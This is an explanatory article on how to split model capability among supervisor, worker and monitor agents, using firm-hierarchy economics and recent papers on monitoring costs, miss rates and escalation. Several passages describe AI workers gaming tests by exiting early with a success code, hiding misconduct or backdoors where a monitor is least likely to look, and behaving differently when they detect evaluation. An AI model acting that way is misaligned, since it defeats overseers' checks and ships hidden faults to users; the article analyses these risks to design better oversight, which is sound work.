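# How to allocate model capability across supervisor, worker and monitor roles

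## The three roles, the budget and what reliable oversight means

A multi-agent system is a group of AI models that work on one job together, each with its own instructions and record of the work so far. They are usually large language models, which read and write text and can also use tools to open files, run programs or search the web. Developers tend to divide the job among three roles. A *supervisor* plans the work, divides it into parts, assigns them and accepts the results. *Workers* carry out the parts. A *monitor* reads the others' plans, reasoning, actions or results and flags errors or misconduct, but does none of the task itself. (The supervisor is also commonly called an orchestrator, lead agent, manager or planner, and a worker is also called an executor or sub-agent.) Strong models usually cost more than weak ones, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose which role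 gets the strong one.

### A coding team

For example, a company might want to move an old billing program into a newer programming language. The supervisor reads the request and the old code, breaks the job into a thousand small tasks and writes instructions for each. Ten workers each take a new task whenever they are free. A worker opens files, edits them, runs tests and hands back a result, which the supervisor accepts or returns. One monitor reads the workers' transcripts, which record everything each worker reasoned, did and saw. When a transcript looks wrong, the monitor raises an alarm and a human engineer investigates. A strong or a weak model can fill any of these twelve positions.

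Some systems keep the roles strictly separate. In *ODSA* (2026), a method for solving problems with many calls to one model, the supervisor never attempts the problem. Only the supervisor keeps a running memory; each worker starts fresh with the problem and one instruction. ODSA also has a verifier, which sees only the problem and the proposed answer. It can catch a wrong answer, but it cannot detect that a worker deleted a file or copied a password while producing a correct one, so for a coding team it matters that the monitor reads transcripts.

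In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) include matching tasks to abilities in the supervisor's job, along with dividing up the work. They warn that a more capable supervisor may assume a worker has skills it lacks and give it a task that is too hard. The failure then appears in the worker's transcript, though the supervisor caused it.

### What strength costs

Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Output (text the model writes) costs more than new input (text it reads for the first time). Cached input, which the model has read before and the provider has kept ready for reuse, is the cheapest. Anthropic's most capable generally available model costs 80 times as much as its cheapest current one, according to the product pages *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The table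 gives prices in dollars per million tokens. Its last column gives the price of a session with 50,000 input tokens, 15,000 output tokens and no caching, the same size as the one-hour coding session in the worked example in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | One session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.50 |
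| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 | $0.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.0125 |

The price gap is smaller than 80-fold for some kinds of work. On cached text it is 20-fold. Haiku's prices also rise fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, which narrows the gap to 16-fold on new text and 4-fold on cached text. A higher price also doesn't buy the same improvement on every task. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 beat the cheaper Opus 5.5 by 49.1% to 45.5% on one set of coding tasks but fell slightly behind it in one ranking on knowledge work.

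A developer can also pay for longer reasoning from the same model. Models write out intermediate steps before they answer, providers bill those steps as output, and Anthropic offers an effort setting that controls how deeply the model thinks. But more text does not reliably mean better work. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 on 500 real software problems, four times each. When they ranked the four runs on each problem by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read and wrote on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and Kimi-K2 had the lowest accuracy of the eight. A model with a low price per token can therefore be poor value if it uses many more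 tokens.

The number of calls also affects cost. A worker with tools proceeds in rounds, and in each round the model receives the whole history again. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the transcript is 60,000 tokens long after 30 rounds, but the worker has received 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 930,000 tokens of input. Bai and colleagues call this growth exponential, but with equal additions it is quadratic. Caching reduces the cost, but in their case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was still the largest cost in every phase of the work.

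A monitor that reads the finished transcript once takes in 60,000 tokens and writes a verdict of a few lines. Even if it reads ten transcripts, it takes in fewer tokens than one worker does. But a monitor that waits for the finished transcript raises the alarm too late to prevent an irreversible action, and one that checks each action before it happens has to reread the growing transcript, as the worker does.

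The supervisor usually handles less text per task than the worker or monitor, at least while it is planning. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) traced token use in ChatDev, a simulated software company in which every agent ran on GPT-5. Over 30 small programming jobs, the design stage used an average of 2.4% of tokens, the first writing of code 8.6%, and code review 59.4%. The review figure isn't a monitor's share, because it combines one agent's criticism of the code with another's rewriting of it. The design figure is better evidence of a supervisor's share, although it comes from only one system. Other experiments have directly compared the cost of planning with that of execution.

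### Two aims and one formula

Finishing more tasks correctly and letting fewer bad outcomes through unnoticed are two easily confused aims that a budget can serve. Suppose two versions of the coding team each attempt a thousand tasks. The first botches 50 and its monitor misses 20 of them, while the second botches 80 and its monitor misses 8. The first team scores higher on any ordinary benchmark, with 950 correct results, but it ships more than twice as many hidden faults. Which team a company should want depends on how much harm a hidden fault does, which could be a lot in a billing program.

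Reliable oversight concerns the hidden faults. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, and distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight that takes place. For example, an organisation may have a good monitor but leave it off to save money.

Two rates describe how well a monitor does. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, define them for misbehaviour, and the same definitions work for errors:

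$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{bad cases not flagged}}{\text{all bad cases}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless cases flagged}}{\text{all harmless cases}}$$

A monitor can get a miss rate of zero by flagging everything, or a false-alarm rate of zero by flagging nothing, so both rates are needed to judge it. Yang and colleagues tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 cases, half of them bad, and found that most models with fewer misses had more false alarms.

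The quantity to minimise is the number of bad outcomes that nobody notices:

$$U = N \times p \times m \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad C_{\text{supervisor}} + C_{\text{workers}} + C_{\text{monitor}} + C_{\text{human}} \le B$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *p* the chance that a task ends badly, *m* the miss rate, each *C* a cost and *B* the budget. A task ends badly if the supervisor accepts a faulty result or if a worker does harm while working on it. With a thousand tasks, a 5% chance that each ends badly and a 20% miss rate, 10 bad outcomes get through on average.

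The supervisor and the workers act on *p*. Clearer instructions, better code and a supervisor that sends back faulty work all lower it. The monitor acts on *m*. (An alarm can also lead to a repair, and then the monitor helps finish tasks too, but only after someone has paid for the second attempt.)

*N* has to stay fixed, since otherwise a team that does nothing would score best. Similarly, the budget has to include the engineer's time, or a monitor that flags everything would score best. In the example, the monitor catches 40 of the 50 bad tasks. The engineer also opens 19 of the 950 harmless tasks if the false alarm rate is 2%, and 190 if it is 20%. The share of alarms that are false grows as misconduct becomes rarer.

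Because *U* is a product, proportions matter and absolute sizes don't. Cutting *p* from 5% to 4% does exactly as much as cutting *m* from 20% to 16%. If *x* is the money spent on the supervisor and workers and *y* the money spent on the monitor, and if the two kinds of spending don't interfere, the best interior split satisfies

$$-\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)} = -\frac{m'(y)}{m(y)}$$

The last dollar spent on each side should buy the same percentage reduction. Real models come in a few sizes, so a developer compares a handful of combinations instead of solving an equation.

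Some software already allocates budgets by this kind of reasoning, but it is designed to finish tasks. *ZEBRA* (2026) has a language model estimate how much each phase of a job (planning, decomposing, implementing, refining) would gain from more money, then divides the budget among the phases before work starts. The paper also notes that the best amounts of planning and verification differ considerably between a $10 and a $100 budget, so a split that works for a small project may not suit a large one. *FutureWeaver* (2025) describes a supervisor that calls on workers with different abilities and costs per call until it has a solution or the money runs out. Both systems aim for better results for the money, and neither includes a miss rate in its objective.

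The formula's factors may not vary independently. A stronger worker makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be subtler and harder to catch, and a monitor built on the same model as the workers may share their blind spots. Measurement is also difficult, because unnoticed defects can't be counted directly. Chan and colleagues suggest logging whether each defect comes to light during review, between review and release, or after release. Defects that surface late give a lower bound on *U*.

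### Error and misconduct

Bad outcomes come from either honest error, where an agent tries to follow its instructions and fails, or misconduct, where it acts against its instructions or the interests of the people it works for. Delegating a task to an agent whose motives differ from one's own creates what economists call the principal–agent problem. An AI agent's motives can differ without an elaborate secret plan. It may simply have learned to get good scores, which a worker can do by making the program exit early with a success code so that the tests appear to pass.

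The two can look identical. A worker that reports a finished task when the code is broken may have misread the test output, or may have read it correctly and lied. Yang and colleagues faced this problem when they built their benchmark, and counted a case as gaming only if two experts agreed that the model was optimising for apparent success while violating the intended task. They had a clearer test for cases in which a misleading hint sways a model. The same model had to answer correctly without the hint and switch to the wrong answer with it. A company reviewing its own logs rarely has such a clean comparison. Chan and colleagues propose that it record, for every incident, how far the behaviour looked goal-directed and how far it looked like a misunderstanding.

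The distinction matters for the budget because honest errors don't adapt to the monitor and misconduct can. A worker that misreads a date format makes the same mistake whoever is watching. One that wants to hide something can choose the moment, the file or the wording that the monitor is least likely to question. A miss rate measured on honest errors may therefore be far too optimistic for misconduct, and it is safer to write the two separately:

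$$U = N\,(p_e m_e + p_c m_c)$$

with *e* for error and *c* for misconduct. Suppose errors occur in 4.9% of tasks and the monitor misses a fifth of them, while misconduct occurs in 0.1% and the monitor misses four fifths. Then of a thousand tasks about 10 hide an error and fewer than one hides misconduct. By count the errors dominate. By damage they may not, if the misconduct is a backdoor in the billing program. Better instructions and more capable workers mostly reduce *p*ₑ. They do much less for a worker that understands its instructions and ignores them, and extra capability may even raise the miss rate for misconduct by making the concealment better.

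### Where the strong model could go

One answer is to use the strongest model as the supervisor, because a mistake in the plan affects all ten workers and there is only one supervisor to pay for. Anthropic markets its models partly this way. It calls Fable 5.2 "our strongest lead agent", says it can coordinate hundreds of sub-agents or more, and lists sub-agent tasks among the uses of Haiku 5.5. This is a vendor's description, and it doesn't compare this approach with other ways to spend the same money.

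Others would give the workers the most capable model, since even a good plan still has to be turned into code. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that Bai and colleagues analyzed, exploring and fixing the code took roughly two thirds of all rounds, and the model can make a mistake in any of them. This choice also multiplies a high price by ten.

The case for using the strongest model as the monitor is that the monitor is the last automatic check before a fault reaches a customer, and it writes very little. Tomašev and colleagues allow that critical tasks may deserve highly accurate oversight at a higher cost. But common practice seems to favor cheaper monitors. Yang and colleagues tested mainly models priced below $10 per million output tokens, because running a monitor in real deployments is expensive.

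A developer can also use one model for every role, as ODSA and the ChatDev experiment did. The supervisor should then be less likely to overestimate its workers, and the monitor is at least nominally as capable as the agents it oversees. But all twelve instances may share the same weaknesses.

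## Span of control: why firms put the ablest people at the top

The case for giving the supervisor the strong model comes from an older argument that economists made about human managers. That argument starts from the *span of control*, the number of people one manager can direct. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas counted the relationships a manager must track: with each subordinate alone, with every possible group of them, and among the subordinates themselves. Five subordinates give 100 relationships, and six give 222. Lyndall Urwick, a British management writer, turned this into a rule that nobody can directly supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks. According to *Span of Control* (Rogers, 1972), writers of this school usually put the limit between three and eight, and later writers doubted that any fixed number was right.

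If a manager can supervise only a limited number of people, a growing firm has to add layers of managers. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, asked what a firm loses by adding those layers.

### What each layer loses

Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. The rest is control loss. His evidence that some loss always occurs came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings down a line. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. After eighteen people had each copied the previous person's version, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat. The participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Conflicting goals increase control loss, but Williamson argued that it occurs even when everyone in the firm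 wants the same thing. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his argument at length.

If each hand-off preserves a share *a* of the intention, *k* hand-offs preserve *a*ᵏ. In a firm with a span of 5 and *a* = 0.9, one head directs 5 managers, who direct 25 foremen, who direct 125 workers. An instruction goes through three hand-offs, so 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the head's intention reaches the workers, and the 125 of them produce as much as 91 perfectly directed workers would.

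If a better head raises the first hand-off to 0.95, output rises by 5.6%. Better foremen who raise the last hand-off to 0.95 add the same 5.6%, because the hand-offs are multiplied together. But the firm has one head and 25 foremen. If a perfectly directed worker produces 2.2 times a worker's wage, the extra output is worth about 11 workers' wages, which the firm can use to give one head a raise or divide among 25 foremen.

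| Who improves | People to upgrade | Gain in output | Most the firm could add to each person's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 5.6% | 11.1 workers' wages |
| Managers | 5 | 5.6% | 2.2 workers' wages |
| Foremen | 25 | 5.6% | 0.45 of a worker's wage |

The table is based on the assumption that the quality of a hand-off depends on the person who gives the instruction. If it depends on the person who receives it, the firm has to upgrade the 5 managers to repair the first hand-off and all 125 workers to repair the last. Hand-offs near the top still take the fewest upgrades to repair, but the head is no longer the person to replace.

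Williamson wanted to explain why firms don't grow forever. In the simple version that Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives, a firm with span *s* and *n* layers, counting the workers, earns

$$P(as)^{n-1} - w_0\sum_{i=1}^{n} s^{\,i-1}\beta^{\,n-i}$$

where *P* is the value of a perfectly directed worker's output, *w*₀ a worker's wage and β the ratio of pay in one layer to pay in the layer below. A new layer multiplies the workers by 5 but the output by only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With β = 1.5 and the numbers above, the firm earns about 10 workers' wages in profit with 25 workers, 23 with 125 and 11 with 625. With 3,125 it loses money. So there is a best size, but it is extremely touchy. Raise *a* to 0.95 in every layer and the best size jumps from 125 workers to 390,625. Nobody should plan a headcount with this formula.

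The firm could also avoid layers by widening the span, but each manager would then have less time per subordinate. Williamson modelled this by letting *a* fall with the span *s*, as $a = e^{-cs^2}$. If *a* is 0.9 at a span of 5, it falls to 0.59 at a span of about 11, which is wide enough to reach 125 workers in two hand-offs. The flatter firm employs 12 superiors instead of 31, but only 35% of the head's intention reaches the workers. This result depends heavily on the chosen curve. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn point out that adding layers can either help or hurt, depending on whether wide spans or extra hand-offs distort instructions more.

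### When subordinates shirk

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, attributed loss of control to laziness instead of misunderstanding and got nearly the opposite result. In their model, as Mookherjee describes it, all employees are identical and would rather not work. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates and report honestly. The firm pays employees caught shirking only for the time they worked, but pays the full wage to anyone who isn't checked. As a supervisor takes on more subordinates, each is checked less often and shirks more, so an owner who supervises everyone personally soon reaches a limit on the firm's size.

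Hiring supervisors removes the limit. The owner can supervise them with the same span, wage and chance of a check that she used for the workers, and they will work as hard as the workers did. They can then do the same for the layer below, and so can each layer after that. If the owner earned more by supervising than she would have by doing the work herself, every extra layer adds profit. Losses of effort don't compound down the hierarchy because the firm restores the incentive at each layer, whereas in Williamson's firm nobody can restore an intention that was lost two layers up.

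A firm can grow without limit if supervisors check at random, but not if employees know exactly when they are being watched. In that case employees work only while watched, so getting 125 people to work half the week takes 62.5 person-weeks of supervision. The supervisors need the same amount of supervision themselves, and so does each level above them, up to the owner, who can supply only one person-week each week.

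Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the whole result, writing that Camacho and White refuted it mathematically in 1981. Mookherjee's 2009 survey treats it as sound and reports that it holds in more realistic variants, such as judging supervisors by what their subordinates produce. The replication argument does follow from its assumptions, so the dispute is really about whether firms resemble them. In *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, Qian (1994) combined the two approaches by multiplying the effort of every layer into the firm's revenue. If nobody can work quite full-time, the losses again compound from layer to layer and limit the firm's size. Mookherjee objects that Qian never explains why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on how hard the subordinates work. One plausible reason is that supervisors also write the instructions, as a model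 that plans and delegates certainly does.

### Why ability goes to the top

Everyone in the 1978 model has the same ability. In *Hierarchy, Ability, and Income Distribution* (1979), Calvo and Wellisz let firms choose whom to hire in a competitive labour market, and found that both the quality of employees and the pay per unit of effective labour rise with position. But even in this theory, the best place for ability depends on relative prices. If a government sets a minimum wage for production workers, firms respond, up to a point, by hiring more and better production workers and fewer, less able and worse-paid supervisors.

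Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, gave the best-known explanation of why talent at the top is worth so much. A manager contributes good decisions, which benefit every subordinate at once, and time, which the manager has to split among them. In one simple version, with a manager of ability *r* and *n* identical workers who each get 1/*n* of the manager's time, a worker produces

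$$r \times \sqrt{r/n}$$

The first *r* is the quality of the manager's decisions, which doesn't shrink as the team grows, and the square root is the help each worker gets, which does shrink. The team produces *n* times this, or $r^{1.5}n^{0.5}$. A manager who is 10% better gets 15% more out of the same team. If the firm also adjusts the team to its most profitable size at a fixed wage, the better manager ends up with 33% more workers and 33% more output. In Rosen's model of a firm with several layers, the effect passes down the chain of command, so a better head improves the work of the managers, who improve the work of everyone below. The model assumes that the head's decisions affect everybody's work. A head who only hands out unrelated tasks from a list would have much less effect.

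In *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979), Keren and Levhari left ability out and asked how wide spans should be. They minimized the total cost of wages and delayed decisions for a hierarchy overseeing a given number of productive units. Spans should generally widen toward the bottom, because narrowing them to speed up decisions takes only a few extra managers at the top but a great many at the foreman level. The less wages matter compared with time, the more equal the best spans become, which fits the more uniform spans of armies. In *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies* (2005), Patacconi derived conditions for the same pattern in a model where managers may duplicate each other's work. For a developer, this suggests a second way to spend on the top of the hierarchy, which is to give the head fewer subordinates so that each gets more attention.

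### Copies instead of employees

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the compounding formula to AI agents. If each hand-off loses a hypothetical 3% of the user's intention, a chain of five agents loses 14.1% and a chain of ten loses 26.3%. The paper proposes giving each agent no wider authority than the one above it, which limits the damage from a misunderstanding far down the chain. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly treats deeper delegation as extra room for agents to depart from what a user authorised. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models carry out nearly any instruction that doesn't trigger a safety filter, so a subtle misreading can pass from agent to agent unquestioned.

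Many AI teams, however, have only one layer. The billing example has a single hand-off, so nothing compounds across layers. The argument for a strong supervisor then rests on two premises. The first is that there is one supervisor for ten workers, and the second is that the hand-off depends more on who writes the instruction than on who reads it. The second may not hold, because a strong worker can often guess what a vague instruction meant. No economist in this tradition measured which side matters more, and finding out for models takes an experiment.

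Loss can still build up over time, since a supervisor bases its next instructions on the workers' reports. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated this loop with one honest boss and one obedient worker, adding a little random garbling to each message. In eight of ten runs, control collapsed within 100 rounds and never recovered. They assumed that poor requests bring back disproportionately worse information. When they made the relationship proportional instead, control fluctuated but did not collapse, so their claim that collapse is inevitable depends on that assumption. The simulation is a reason to worry about long-running supervisors that never look at the work itself, but it isn't evidence that they fail.

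The economics of pay changes more. In a human firm the ablest person can hold only one job. A developer can put the strongest model in all 156 positions of the example firm at the same price per token, so there is no wage ladder and the developer must decide how much strength to buy for each layer. At the session prices given earlier, staffing every position with Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $1.95. Replacing only the head with Claude Fable 5.2 adds $0.99, or 51%, to the bill. In the human firm with β = 1.5, the head's entire salary is 2% of the wage bill. If every position starts with Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead, the bill is $39 and the stronger head adds 2%. The argument that there is only one supervisor to pay for is therefore weaker when the workers are very cheap. The strong head can still be worth its price, because an 80-fold step in price should buy a bigger improvement than a 4-fold step,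 and the finished work may be worth far more than the tokens.

Shirking may matter less for AI agents. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that the obstacles to unlimited firm growth seem intrinsic to humans. Most people dislike work and communicate slowly, while agents exchange information almost instantly and developers can, at least in principle, design their rewards so that they don't shirk. That would remove Calvo and Wellisz's reason for supervision but not Williamson's. However, Hadfield and Koh also say that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising for, and a worker that games its tests is in effect shirking. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can detect when someone is evaluating them. If workers can do this on the job, they resemble employees who know when the supervisor is watching, and supervision stops scaling in that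 case.

Copies also make mistakes together. Suppose an ambiguous instruction has a 10% chance of misleading any one foreman. On average, 2.5 of the 25 foremen get it wrong, whether they are people or copies of one model. If they err independently, there is practically no chance that all 25 get it wrong. If their errors are perfectly correlated, that chance is 10%, and the head can't spot the mistake by comparing the foremen's work. Hadfield and Koh give this correlation as a reason the errors of copied agents may not average out.

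Using different models as workers doesn't help when the supervisor's instructions are wrong. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that the agents below a central orchestrator generally can't see the whole task. In the billing example, a supervisor that writes the wrong rounding rule into its instructions gets back a thousand results that are all wrong in the same way. A stronger supervisor should make such mistakes less often, but when it does make one, a monitor that compares each worker's conduct with its instructions will find nothing wrong.

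### How many agents one model can direct

Time limits how many workers a human manager can supervise. For a model, the limit is context, the text it can take in at once, and it may use that text less well as the amount grows. The 60,000-token transcripts from the earlier example add up to 600,000 tokens for ten workers. Haiku 5.5 would reach its higher price band before it finished the second transcript. A supervisor that reads a 1,000-token summary from each worker needs only 10,000 tokens, but it misses anything the summaries leave out. Williamson described the same tradeoff for executives, who gain breadth by giving up detail.

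*Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) gives some idea of how much work a supervisor does. In its experiments, each supervisor step involved writing a directive, delegating it to a specialist and processing the specialist's long output. The experiments allowed up to 20 such steps, but the main analysis covers the first six, partly because of a saturation effect in current models. Those six steps amounted to roughly 20 to 30 ordinary reasoning steps. These figures concern how long one supervisor can keep working, which is related to its span of control but not the same.

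Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models how much a manager's span of control could widen as technology improves. Each subordinate takes up a share *c* of the manager's time, so the widest possible span is 1/*c*. AI tools shrink the routine part of *c* but leave a residual *f* for consequential decisions that the manager can't easily test before committing. If each worker takes 10% of the manager's time, the widest span is 10. If 2 of those 10 percentage points are irreducible judgement, AI can raise the span to at most 50. If *f* were 0, the span could grow without limit. Farach wrote the model for people managing people and says that applying it to people who supervise AI agents needs a separate test.

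The residual may be smaller for an AI supervisor, because it can often have one worker try each option. Where it can't, a stronger supervisor might not do much better. Farach cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026) in which models chose correctly 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. In a comparison of two models, more reasoning made little difference overall.

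In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) derive flatter hierarchies and wider spans for firms that replace people with AI, assuming that the cost of AI capability rises no faster than the cost of human skill. They also cite a model by Xu and colleagues in which the span changes direction as AI improves; Farach describes it as narrowing before it widens.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between two spans for AI agents, the number of workers per orchestrator and the number of agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. They give no figure for either. They expect the best span to depend on the task, the capabilities of everyone involved and how much reliability matters compared with cost. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as supervisors of agent swarms, likewise sets no ideal number. Its grading criteria include whether the task's structure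 justifies the number of helpers, and they penalise subtasks too broad for one helper to finish. This is close to Urwick's qualification about interlocking work. A thousand independent file conversions can support a much wider span than ten changes to the same function.

Anthropic says Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of sub-agents, which describes how many it can launch and keep track of, but doesn't say at what number the quality of its supervision drops. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of that number for any model, although experiments on how coordination overhead grows with team size come close. A direct test would add identical workers until the results got worse, once under a strong supervisor and once under a weak one. Rosen's model predicts that the strong supervisor could manage more workers before that happened.

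## Knowledge hierarchies: weak workers who pass hard cases upward

*Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) describes a firm in which workers pass problems up, unlike Williamson's and Rosen's firms, where instructions come down from the boss. Production workers learn to solve the common problems. When a worker meets one she can't solve, she asks someone who knows more, and if that person can't solve it either, it goes up another layer. The supervisor in this model only answers questions and doesn't plan, assign or inspect work. In the billing example, weak models would convert the ordinary files and pass a strong model only the unusual ones, such as a file with an undocumented tax rule.

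Garicano argues for this arrangement by imagining a swap. Suppose the expert knows how to solve a common kind of problem and the workers know how to solve a rarer kind that is equally hard to learn. If they swapped knowledge, the firm could solve the same problems with the same effort spent on learning, but the workers would ask fewer questions. So the workers should learn to solve the common problems. The argument also assumes that it is hard to tell in advance who can solve a problem. Otherwise, the firm could send each problem straight to the right person.

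### How many workers one expert can serve

Suppose each question takes up a share *h* of the expert's time, and workers solve a share *F* of their tasks alone. Then *n* workers with one task each send up *n*(1 − *F*) questions, and the expert's time runs out when

$$h\,n\,(1-F) = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{1}{h(1-F)}$$

Halving the workers' failure rate doubles the span. With *h* = 0.1, the span is 25 when workers solve 60% of their tasks and 50 when they solve 80%.

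*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys later versions of the model, including one where each person's ability is fixed, which is closer to buying a ready-made AI model. If the expert can solve a share *s* of all tasks, a team of *n* workers finishes *s* × *n* tasks. Raising *s* from 90% to 95% adds 2.5 finished tasks when the expert has 50 workers, but only 1.25 when she has 25. Better workers pass up fewer tasks, which lets a scarce expert support more of them, so improving either the workers or the expert raises the value of improving the other.

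But *F* affects only the size of the team. As long as workers ask whenever they are stuck, the team finishes the same share of its tasks with mediocre workers as with good ones, although the mediocre ones use more of the expert's time. This is why it can be worthwhile to put lower-paid workers under an expert. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report a study of French manufacturers by Caliendo and colleagues that is consistent with this. Firms with a single layer paid an average of €27.17 an hour, while firms with four layers paid an average of €16.90 in the bottom layer and €87.66 in the top. These averages compare very different firms, but wages in the existing layers also fell when the same firm added a layer.

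A developer can run as many copies of the expert as it likes, so the constraint is money rather than time, and *h* becomes the price of a question. That price depends mostly on how much the expert reads. If Claude Fable 5.2 reads a worker's whole 60,000-token transcript as new input and writes 1,000 tokens of advice, the question costs 52 cents, about half of the $1 session in the earlier price table. If it reads a 2,000-token summary instead, the question costs under 6 cents. If workers solve 80% of their tasks and ask about the rest, the price of one Fable session covers the questions from about 10 tasks with full transcripts and about 90 with summaries. However, a worker that misunderstands why it is stuck will write a poor summary.

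At these prices the formula favours very cheap workers. Replacing Claude Haiku 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 adds about 24 cents to each worker's session. At 52 cents a question, the better worker pays for itself only if it asks at least 46 fewer questions per hundred tasks. If Haiku already solved 80%, there would be only 20 questions to save. (The success rates here are invented, and the sum assumes that a weak worker can carry out the strong model's advice.)

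### Workers who don't notice that they have failed

A knowledge hierarchy depends on workers recognising the tasks they can't do. In Garicano's model, they do this effortlessly and without error. As Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg put it, a stuck worker "only knows that she does not know the solution". She doesn't know who has the answer, but she never mistakes a wrong answer for a right one.

Suppose instead that workers solve 80% of their tasks and notice only half of their failures. They now escalate 10% of tasks instead of 20%, so the span appears to double to 100, but another 10% of tasks contain undetected errors. The table extends the example, with *h* = 0.1 and an expert who can solve everything that reaches her.

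| Tasks the worker solves | Failures it notices | Questions per 100 tasks | Apparent span | Unreported failures per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| 80% | All | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 90% | All | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 80% | Half | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 80% | None | 0 | Unlimited | 20 |

Counting questions alone doesn't distinguish the third row from the fourth. If a company takes a falling escalation rate as a sign that its workers have improved, it may be mistaking growing overconfidence for skill, and it would then probably assign more workers to the expert.

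Workers can also escalate too often. If they notice every failure but also escalate a quarter of the tasks they could have solved, they send up 40 questions per hundred tasks instead of 20, and the span falls from 50 to 25. This wastes money, but every failure still reaches the supervisor.

Recent tests suggest that language models are poor at this judgement. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs and can't find or infer, and gives it a tool for asking a human. Models solved 75–89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had complete information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The benchmark also scores the agent's questions, penalising both needless questions and failures to ask, and no model did well on both counts. Ordinary work should go wrong less often, because these tasks are built so that guessing fails.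 The tasks also test whether an agent notices missing information, which isn't quite the same as noticing that a problem is too hard. A stronger model might not know the missing fact either, in which case the question has to go to a person.

Whether a worker should ask for help depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of asking. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), a model makes a prediction, then either acts on it and risks the cost of an error, or hands the case to a human at a fixed cost. It should escalate when the chance of an error times its cost exceeds the cost of escalating. If a bad conversion costs $10 to repair and a question costs 52 cents, a worker should ask whenever it is less than about 95% sure. Overconfident models acted when they should have escalated, and underconfident ones escalated decisions they could have handled.

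The differences between models didn't correspond to size or architecture, and they appeared even within one model family. So a developer who pays for a stronger worker shouldn't assume that it will ask for help at better moments, and has to test for that separately. A stronger worker will still fail less often, so there will be fewer failures for it to miss.

Training seems to help more. *Act or Escalate?* reports that a model fine-tuned on examples that reason explicitly about uncertainty and costs made near-optimal decisions, including in subject areas the training didn't cover. In *HiL-Bench*, rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for well-judged questions also made it better at seeking help.

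In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weak model continually estimates its chance of success from signs of uncertainty in its output, and defers to a stronger model when the expected benefit justifies it. The paper proves a bound relating the gains to the accuracy of these estimates, and in simulations the method failed when the estimates were poor. It is still unknown whether current models' uncertainty signals are accurate enough.

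Escalation also depends on honesty. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg describe work by Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo on markets in which a worker can misstate how hard a problem is and an expert can exaggerate how much she knows. In their solution, the experts keep the profits and workers' pay depends partly on results. For a model, the nearest equivalent to pay is the reward it receives in training. A worker rewarded for tasks that looked finished has learned not to ask for help, and one that wants to hide misconduct has no reason to escalate it. Letting the worker decide when to escalate is therefore a way to handle honest errors, and it works only as well as the worker can recognise its own limits.

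### AI at the bottom, AI at the top

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI agents to this kind of hierarchy. All the agents have the same fixed knowledge, and there are more of them than people can work with. All of them can answer questions, but only autonomous agents can take on tasks.

If autonomous AI knows about as much as ordinary workers did before it arrived, firms use it as a worker, and the most knowledgeable people become its experts. Experts whose former workers knew less than the AI then support more workers, and those whose former workers knew more support fewer. If AI knows as much as the existing experts, firms use it to answer questions from the least knowledgeable people, and every human who remains an expert supports more workers than before.

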